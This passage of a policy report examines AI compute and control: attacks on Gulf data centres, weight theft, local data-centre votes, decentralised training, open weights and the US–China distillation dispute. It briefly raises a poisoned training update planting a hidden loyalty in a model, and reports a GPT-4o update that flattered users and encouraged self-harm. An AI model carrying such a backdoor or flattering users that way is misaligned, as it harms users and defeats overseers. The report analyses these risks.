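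In the model, the UAE is one of the two countries that companies would choose for the best return, and it is not a democracy. To compete with it, democracies would have to approve data centres faster, which usually means giving local people less time to object.

### Drone strikes and stolen weights

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the very largest), according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*,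 2026).

Amazon divides its UAE region into three "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. Drone attacks disabled two of the three. Separating buildings within one country works well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an enemy can choose to hit several on the same day.

A backup in another country would be safer, but sovereignty rules can prevent this. If Abu Dhabi requires its data to stay in the emirate, it cannot keep a spare copy in Europe. Estonia avoids this problem by storing copies of important government data in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's.

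Hosting foreign companies can also make a country a target. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, though the military has not said whether the strikes affected its work. People in the UAE lost banking and food-delivery services because of a war between other countries, and Iran has threatened more data centres in the region. Four months after the strikes, the United States loosened its chip controls on the UAE, partly in recognition of the UAE's support in the war, which will put more valuable targets within range of Iran's drones.

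The risk of theft, by contrast, rises with every additional site that holds a copy of a closed model's weights. The RAND Corporation study that set out the five-level security scale mentioned earlier advises developers to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems.

Suppose that each site has a 5% chance per year of being shut down by an attack or accident and a 2% chance of having its model weights stolen, and that all these events are independent. A developer with one site has a 5% chance of losing its whole service. With three sites, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance of a theft rises from 2% to 6%. With ten sites, the chance of a theft is 18%, and the extra sites add almost no resilience. These numbers are invented, but the pattern suggests that closed frontier models should run at a few well-protected sites in different countries.

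That advice doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can already download them. A ministry running Kimi K3 on its own servers has to protect its data and keep the power on, but it has no secret weights to guard. Widely scattered national sites are therefore much safer when they run open-weight models than when they hold copies of a closed one.

Governments could make access to chips conditional on good security. The US Diffusion Rule would have done this by requiring approved data centres to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, but the US government had stopped enforcing the rule by then.

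### What a town can refuse

Local governments have power over a data centre's building but not over the AI models inside. Depending on state law, they can refuse to rezone land, limit a site's size, set terms for water and sometimes electricity, and negotiate over taxes. But a council that approves a data centre generally cannot choose which company's AI it will run or find out what people use it for.

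Towns will face more of these decisions. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. A data centre can bring jobs and property tax revenue, but opponents in the United States worry about water, noise and pressure on the grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger about utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers have fought these projects for years.

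On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

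Not all of these votes stopped construction. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Most of the opponents' other victories presumably came from defeating proposals that favoured data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some of the Illinois questions were only advisory.

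The 41 places are not a random sample either, since people tend to organise a vote where they already object to a project. But opposition extends beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio already has more than 200 and held 21 of the 41 votes.

Carnegie estimates that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million. If that is right, the owner should be willing to pay a town generously for a quick decision. The town might ask the owner to pay for grid upgrades, or to reserve some computing time for a local university, which would at least give residents some use of the machines. But the town has this leverage only if the company can't build as quickly elsewhere. Each new ban therefore strengthens the position of the towns that are still willing to negotiate.

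Local refusals can spread construction out or push it elsewhere, depending partly on what voters refuse. Four Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski give a figure of 130–180 megawatts for 100,000 chips, so a site just under the limit could hold about 14,000 to 19,000. That is plenty for running models, but a frontier cluster would require at least six such sites and a way of training across them. Similar limits in many towns would encourage smaller and more scattered data centres, though one company could still own them all.

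An outright ban gives a company no reason to build smaller, so the company is more likely to move the project elsewhere. The November votes are too recent to know where the rejected projects will go. Carnegie's model suggests companies will look for the fastest approval, which could mean a rural county where residents have no right to call a binding vote, or a country such as the UAE. In either case, the people living near the data centre would have less say over it than the voters who turned it down.

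## Can a frontier model be trained on computers that no single owner controls?

Volunteers and small companies have trained language models on machines pooled over the internet. Training the largest of these models took about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025. Slow connections used to be the main obstacle, but researchers have found ways to cut the traffic between machines several hundredfold. Gathering enough machines is harder. Even when many people have supplied the hardware, one organisation has usually decided who could take part.

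### Why training normally needs fast links

During training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. After each batch of text, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust every weight to improve the predictions. Large training runs usually divide each batch among many machines that start with the same weights. The machines average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so they begin the next step with identical weights.

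A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model. Chips in a data centre update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They can do this because the links between servers carry tens of gigabytes a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts internet connections at hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times slower.

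For a model with 10 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one exchange between machines is 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits), which takes 160 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size that the company Prime Intellect trained with partners in 2024, needed about 23 seconds of computing per step. If its machines had made such an exchange after every step, they would have spent almost 90% of their time waiting.

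Ordinary training also stops when one machine fails, because the others cannot finish the step without it. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s involved 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned the whole cluster and could swap in a spare, whereas a volunteer's computer may disconnect without warning and never reconnect.

### Training separately, then averaging

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that groups of machines can work alone for long periods and still produce one good model. Each of k groups starts with the same weights, θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, and trains on its own share of the data for H steps. Group i finishes with weights θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾. The groups then average how far each has moved from the shared starting point:

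Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)

A second algorithm, called the outer optimiser, applies this average to the shared weights, and every group begins the next round from the result:

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = OuterOpt(θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, Δ⁽ᵗ⁾)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two groups change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts this average from 1.00, giving 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds.

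If the groups exchange results every 500 steps, the 160 seconds in the earlier example average about 0.3 seconds per step. In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model this way. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

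The largest model in those experiments had only 400 million parameters, and later results are less favourable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group to eight harms the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

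The method has worked over real connections. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes machines on three continents that trained separately for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, then took one to seven minutes to exchange results. The machines spent 83% of the time computing when spread across continents, and 96% when all were in the United States.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compressed the exchanges much further. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. After 20 minutes of computing, participants needed 70 seconds to synchronise a 72-billion-parameter model over connections that a good office might have.

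### Memory, unreliable machines and cheating

Participants also need enough memory to hold the model, however quickly they can exchange data. DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in each group of computers, along with gradients and the optimiser's records, so a 10-billion-parameter model takes up several times the 20 gigabytes needed for its weights alone. Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

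Avraham and colleagues split their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages so that ordinary graphics cards could help train it. Each machine held one stage and passed its results to a machine holding the next. They compressed this traffic about a hundredfold. For the same computing power, the run achieved 63% as much training as a centralised run on H100s would have.

Over 40 days, machines joined the system 669 times and left it 607 times, and the software routed work around the missing machines.

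Dishonest participants are harder to deal with. They might submit worthless updates to collect a reward, or try to damage the model. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator program tested a sample of the updates on small amounts of text to see whether they improved the model's predictions. A participant lost points if their update helped more with random text than with their assigned text, because this suggested copying. The system also limited the influence of unusually large updates. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them.

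These checks should catch laziness and crude sabotage. They might miss an update that improves the model's predictions while also giving it a hidden loyalty. That danger is speculative, but a training run open to strangers gives more people the chance to attempt such an attack.

### One company with many sites

Low-communication training does not disperse control if one company owns all the machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant data centres, and "decentralised" only when a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them.

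Large developers already train models across more than one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. One reason is that it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of many places than 10 gigawatts in one.

A company that can afford its own cables may not need to make its sites exchange updates less often. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would synchronise after every step, which would add at most 5% to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

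Spreading out training also makes a company's own runs more robust to hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates frequent failures among 1.2 million chips. With the chips split into eight semi-independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed machines.

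A company with 23 sites also depends less on any one town or power supplier. These techniques could therefore strengthen the largest developers as well as their challengers.

### The largest public runs

Four reported training runs show what groups have achieved by pooling machines over the internet. The compute figures are approximate, calculated as six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations | Quality |
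|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at once | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, mostly consumer | 2.6 × 10²² | Close to a centralised run of the same model |

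MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. Consilience did no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1 did only slightly better. Covenant-72B was a real advance, narrowly beating the 65.6% that Lidin and colleagues measured for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text.

But LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and was not the best model even then. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions that frontier models had largely mastered well before 2026. The evidence suggests that pooled training can match a centralised run of similar size, but that no public pooled run has come close to the best models of its day.

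Pooling may work better for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Machines can generate these attempts with little communication between them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way over an open global network. However, the project started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the trained model seemed worse than the original. It is unclear whether pooling was the cause.

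### Could a network gather enough chips?

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would, and the evidence from 2026 supports that doubt. At 20-fold annual growth, the largest pooled run should have reached about 10²⁵ operations by now, but the largest so far appears to be Covenant-72B, which used less than a twentieth of that.

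Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as GPT-4's training run used. This comparison overstates what such a network could do in training, because simulating proteins is a very different kind of work from training a model.

Bitcoin's network runs on about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI chips would support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is enough for a frontier model. But Bitcoin miners buy machines because they expect to make money. A training network would have to pay chip owners about as much as they could earn by renting the chips to others, and a model that anyone can download for free brings in little revenue.

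Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, hopes to solve this by keeping the weights inside the network. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a design in which no participant can assemble the full model, so the contributors could jointly charge for its use, which would give them a reason to join. The design would also prevent them from copying the model, whereas participants in a DiLoCo run can copy it because each group holds all the weights.

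For now, one rich donor can support a larger training run than any of these networks can. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. The run uses eleven Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, 792 in total, and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is almost six times as many operations as Covenant-72B's training used.

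### Who is in charge of a pooled run?

Pooling machines spreads the ability to build a model among many owners, but somebody still has to choose the model's design and training data, admit participants and reject bad work. In the Pluralis-8B run, a single program, the Authorizer, controlled which machines could join. Pluralis also hosted the services that saved copies of the model during training. The claim that no single party ever holds the full weights therefore seems to apply more to the contributors than to Pluralis.

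Covenant-72B relied on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Covenant AI, which developed the model, left the network in April 2026, a month after the report on the model came out. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping effective control of the network. Dare said Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's projects and made changes without consensus. Steeves responded without addressing the claims directly, so outsiders cannot easily judge them. If Dare is right, one person could put pressure on a project even though dozens of other people owned its machines.

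The Covenant run also relied on central storage, through which participants exchanged their updates. Cloudflare, an American company, ran that storage and could presumably have closed their accounts.

A few governments or established companies might train a frontier model together more successfully than thousands of strangers. On Epoch AI's figures, eight sites would lose about a third of the value of their compute, far less than a network of thousands. Kryś and colleagues point out that sensitive data could stay in the country it came from. Middle powers that wanted to build a frontier model together could each keep their chips at home, but they would still need to buy those chips and agree on the training data, the safety tests and who would receive the weights. This is speculative, since none of the four public runs was carried out by an alliance of governments.

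### What happens to oversight?

Governments can oversee large data centres fairly easily, because there are few of them, they use a lot of electricity and they belong to known companies. Some rules also treat training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training weakens this approach. A pooled run may use machines in many countries, with no site large enough to attract attention and no operator who can account for the whole run.

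So far the effect is small. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the number used to train Covenant-72B. But because algorithms keep improving, a pooled network that stayed years behind the frontier could eventually train a model as capable as those that worry governments today.

Controls on chips would still have some effect, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number needed, and the quality loss may increase that number. Companies with large clusters can also adopt any improvement that volunteers discover.

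Shutting down a shared model could be harder than finding it. Anyone running an open-weight model at scale usually does so in a data centre that some government can reach. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a network of equals might one day train or run a model with no central point, so a court would have nobody it could order to stop. No training system had achieved this when they wrote in 2025, and both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B still depended on central services. Supporters of decentralisation want to remove those services because they let one company shut people out, but a government would use the same services to halt a dangerous run.

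## How much power do open weights and open research hand over?

Most people who want a strong model of their own can download one instead of training one. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it launched the model as an online service. Like the Kenyan university, anyone who downloads the weights can run, keep and fine-tune the model without Moonshot's help or knowledge. They can inspect its internal calculations as well as its answers.

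Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and much of the know-how, including which experiments failed. They also decide whether to publish the next model. Fine-tuning might teach Kimi K3 a hospital's record-keeping rules, but it will not make a 2026 model as capable as one from 2028.

The licence can also withhold some legal rights. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that large commercial users of the previous generation, K2, only had to display the model's name. Almost all the cloud platforms that resell models exceed the new threshold, according to the blog Interconnected.

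A university that runs Kimi K3 for its own researchers probably doesn't need to negotiate with Moonshot. A small company without servers is in a weaker position because it has to buy access from a cloud company, which may need Moonshot's agreement. But Moonshot would have to enforce the licence in court, which is much slower than switching off a service.

### What fully open research adds

Suppose a model keeps making mistakes about Kenyan land law. A researcher who has only the weights can test the model and fine-tune it. If they also have the training data, they can check whether it includes the relevant statutes, and with the training code they can add the statutes and train the model again. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) gives OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, as an example of a model that developers can study and rebuild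 in this way.

The Marin project, which began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026, goes further by making the process public during training. Other researchers can follow its decisions without waiting for the finished model and paper.

Repeating such a run is still expensive. Marin's takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 1.9 million hours on an H100 that sustained 400 trillion operations a second. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost about $5.6 million, more than the University of Cape Town's entire $4.2 million grant for shared African computing.

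Open research may help a newcomer more than a finished set of weights, because it can spare them experiments that others have already run. Z.ai spent only 12% of its $216 million research and development compute budget on final training runs, and about $190 million on everything else. If published results had let it skip half of that other work, it would have saved $95 million. Half is a generous assumption, since a method that works at one scale may fail at another.

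People cannot learn every skill from documents. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) identifies experience in building and leading large open projects as the scarce resource, in Europe as elsewhere. These projects need someone to assemble the team, build a community and settle conflicts.

### The cost of running Kimi K3

The earlier minimum of 18 H100 chips for the Kenyan university assumed that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The files Moonshot published take up 1.56 terabytes and would need 20 chips. Chips usually come eight to a server, so the university would buy three servers with 24 chips in total. That would leave about 360 gigabytes of memory for conversations in progress.

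Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 chips makes more sense for a service with many users than for a single researcher, who would leave most of the machine idle. Kimi K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. Nvidia puts the number at 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion, or less than 4%. But the next token may need different weights, so all of them have to stay in memory. This makes the model expensive to start running, though each extra answer is fairly cheap.

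If the 64 chips last four years, their $2.2 million price comes to about $540,000 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a frontier cluster imply roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $130,000 a year. The total of $670,000 a year, before staff and the rest of the servers, would buy about 2,800 subscriptions to a commercial service at $20 a month. A university with fewer regular users than that would pay more than the price of subscriptions for the control that comes with running its own chips.

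Renting 64 chips for 2,000 working hours a year, again at $3 per chip per hour, would cost $384,000. That is cheaper than owning them, but the cloud company could cut the university off.

National research networks, large banks and most governments could afford either arrangement, but a rural clinic or a three-person start-up would have to use a hosted service or a smaller model.

| Model | Memory for weights at four bits | 80 GB chips needed for weights | Cost of those chips |
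|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 TB | 18 | $610,000 |
| A 750-billion-parameter model | 375 GB | 5 | $170,000 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 35 GB | 1 | $34,000 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | None; a good laptop will do | – |

The second row matters because of GLM-5.4, a model that Z.AI released on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A 750-billion-parameter model fits on one eight-chip server. If other developers can do the same, many more organisations will be able to run something close to the best open-weight models.

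The smallest models are far behind on hard programming and research tasks, but they can translate a leaflet, transcribe a meeting or sort incoming letters without an internet connection.

### Who is using open-weight models?

Open weights give people the power to change a model, and many people use it. Munga reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's. In March, Luong (2026) had put the Qwen figure at over 100,000 in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. These counts are weak evidence of how many people use the adapted models, because a derivative may be a compressed copy that hardly anyone downloads.

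Usage figures support the same conclusion. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, were Chinese. In the Menlo Ventures survey a year earlier, Chinese open-weight models accounted for only 1% of large American companies' AI work. Adoption has probably grown since then, but the two measures also differ. OpenRouter counts tokens, so cheap models rank highly, and its customers are developers who like to shop around.

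Most of those customers never work with the weights directly. They benefit because several hosts can offer the same model, which keeps prices down and lets them switch if one host drops it. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service in a similar way, and says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters has more control because it "substantially retrained" a Qwen model and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure.

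Munga describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. In Uganda, the developer of the multilingual model Sunflower first built on Qwen 3. For newer work it used Google's open-weight Gemma, whose smaller models cost about the same to train but need less computing power to run. They can also run on a phone and handle speech, which helps people who cannot read well.

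Sunflower is only one case, and Munga uses it to argue that the United States should offer more competitive open models. But it is useful because the developer chose a model for its size and cost, then changed supplier when a better fit became available. Neither Google nor Alibaba had to approve the use. Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, similarly presents openness as a way to give people more agency over AI and long-term independence.

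Only people with engineers and some hardware gain control directly. A farmer who uses a Ugandan language app gets a service that no American company had much reason to build, but she has no say in how it works except through the Ugandan organisation that runs it.

### Depending on a few Chinese developers

Luong describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights bring more users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract still more users. Publishing weights can therefore increase a developer's influence even though the developer gives up control of each copy. CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption creates structural dependencies that give the Chinese Communist Party leverage.

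The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China make this case most fully in a joint report of 20 November. They compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees think the models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and put it in a product without disclosing where it came from. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

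The comparison works well for tracing but less well for leverage. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to stop serving American customers, Airbnb's American hosting providers could keep running the Qwen models they already had. Sunflower's developer found a substitute for newer work, although the committees warn that replacing a model can take months.

Losing future releases is a more serious risk. The committees report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and they see licences like Moonshot's as a sign that developers are starting to charge for what they used to give away. Companies that lose money on every generation of models may stop publishing them even if no government interferes. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable fallback for dependent states than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one.

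Meta, Nvidia, Reflection and Google also publish American open-weight models, but the committees found that the United States has no competitive alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance the market demands. A country that lost access to Chinese models would therefore have to accept weaker or more expensive ones for a while. Fully open projects offer some protection, since another group could continue the work if the original team stopped, provided it could pay for the chips.

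### The dispute of July 2026

Before Kimi K3 appeared, a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

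After Kimi K3's launch, Axios reported that officials were again looking for ways to limit American use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites Axios as reporting that officials preferred a mixture of regulatory pressure, procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings to an outright ban. The article adds that putting a laboratory on the Entity List would effectively block American access to its technology. This is doubtful, because the list mainly restricts what people supply to a company. Z.AI is already on the list, and its open-weight models remain available.

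The reports alarmed companies that build on these models. On 24 July a group including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft published a joint statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The statement does not mention China. Its signatories argue that:

- start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task;
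- rivalry among developers, hosts and chip makers lowers costs and spreads the gains;
- customers who hold the weights can keep their data and avoid being locked in to one provider;
- many independent teams can find and fix weaknesses, whereas a closed model may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

They accept that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

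Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the president, the commerce secretary and other officials through the newly formed Little Tech Association. They warned that a ban on Chinese open models would cripple the next generation of American start-ups and asked for targeted safeguards instead, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House adviser, said losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

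That headline overstates how far the two companies agreed. Both had warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but OpenAI told Axios on 22 July that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". It wanted a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly, manage the risks and get the strongest tools to cyber defenders, but didn't explain how this would treat open weights. OpenAI signed the joint statement a few days later. Google also signed, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

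In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address that threat, because the most dangerous system might be one a government trained in secret. A ban would not stop criminals either, because it would apply to legitimate American businesses and criminals are unlikely to be among them.

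Amodei instead wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with what the joint statement says about access, competition and customer control, but he doesn't think that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he fears that an attacker could use a capable model to make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

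Everyone in this dispute had something to gain. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models create more customers for Nvidia's chips and lower costs for companies such as Replit, which sells services built on other developers' models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and two of Amodei's three measures would slow its cheapest competitors.

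Neither side wanted to ban open releases, although their arguments made them seem further apart. Their disagreement about testing is harder to resolve. Developers can repair or withdraw a closed model that fails a test after launch, but they have to test an open model before releasing its weights. A mandatory test could therefore block some open releases even without a ban. American law also has little power over a company that publishes its weights from Beijing, which is why Amodei says testing would need China's cooperation.

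### Distillation and the supply of new models

In April, before the July dispute, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based organisations of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the administration supported open-source AI but could impose sanctions and Entity List designations for covert distillation that amounted to theft, according to TechRadar.

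MeriTalk reports that in an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies had done this over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to the advisory. The Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and platforms.

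The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to how these companies used it. The joint statement of July similarly distinguishes ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction. Advocates of open models worry that officials will get this distinction wrong and restrict models that developers trained independently.

It is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. A few billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 1% of the text used to train even Covenant-72B, the largest pooled model. But a strong model's worked answers to difficult problems can improve another model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. If those answers are essential, the best open-weight models depend partly on the closed companies whose power they are supposed to limit.

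A recent delay suggests that Z.AI depends to some extent on distilling American models. The Business Times reports that the company missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's measures, which stops users from altering the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. The newspaper's account of Z.AI's problems relies on an anonymous source, however, and the company still released GLM-5.4.

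By late November the administration had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor punished the companies for distillation. The Pentagon had already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, and in July Senator Tom Cotton's office published a letter proposing to extend such bans to more Chinese models and to all federal contractors. Yet AsiaOne reports that in September a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

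Officials were also discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The House committees recommended finding out where Chinese models are running, penalising illicit extraction and building an American alternative.

The rule on renting chips abroad, in force since 19 November, could reduce the supply of open models more than any of these proposals. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose a Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out. Just before the next release, a user who relied only on Moonshot would be ten months behind if releases were six months apart, and sixteen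 months behind if they were a year apart.

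## What are the security costs of releasing weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ways to respond if people misuse the model or it proves faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and which the company could not have recalled, however serious the fault.

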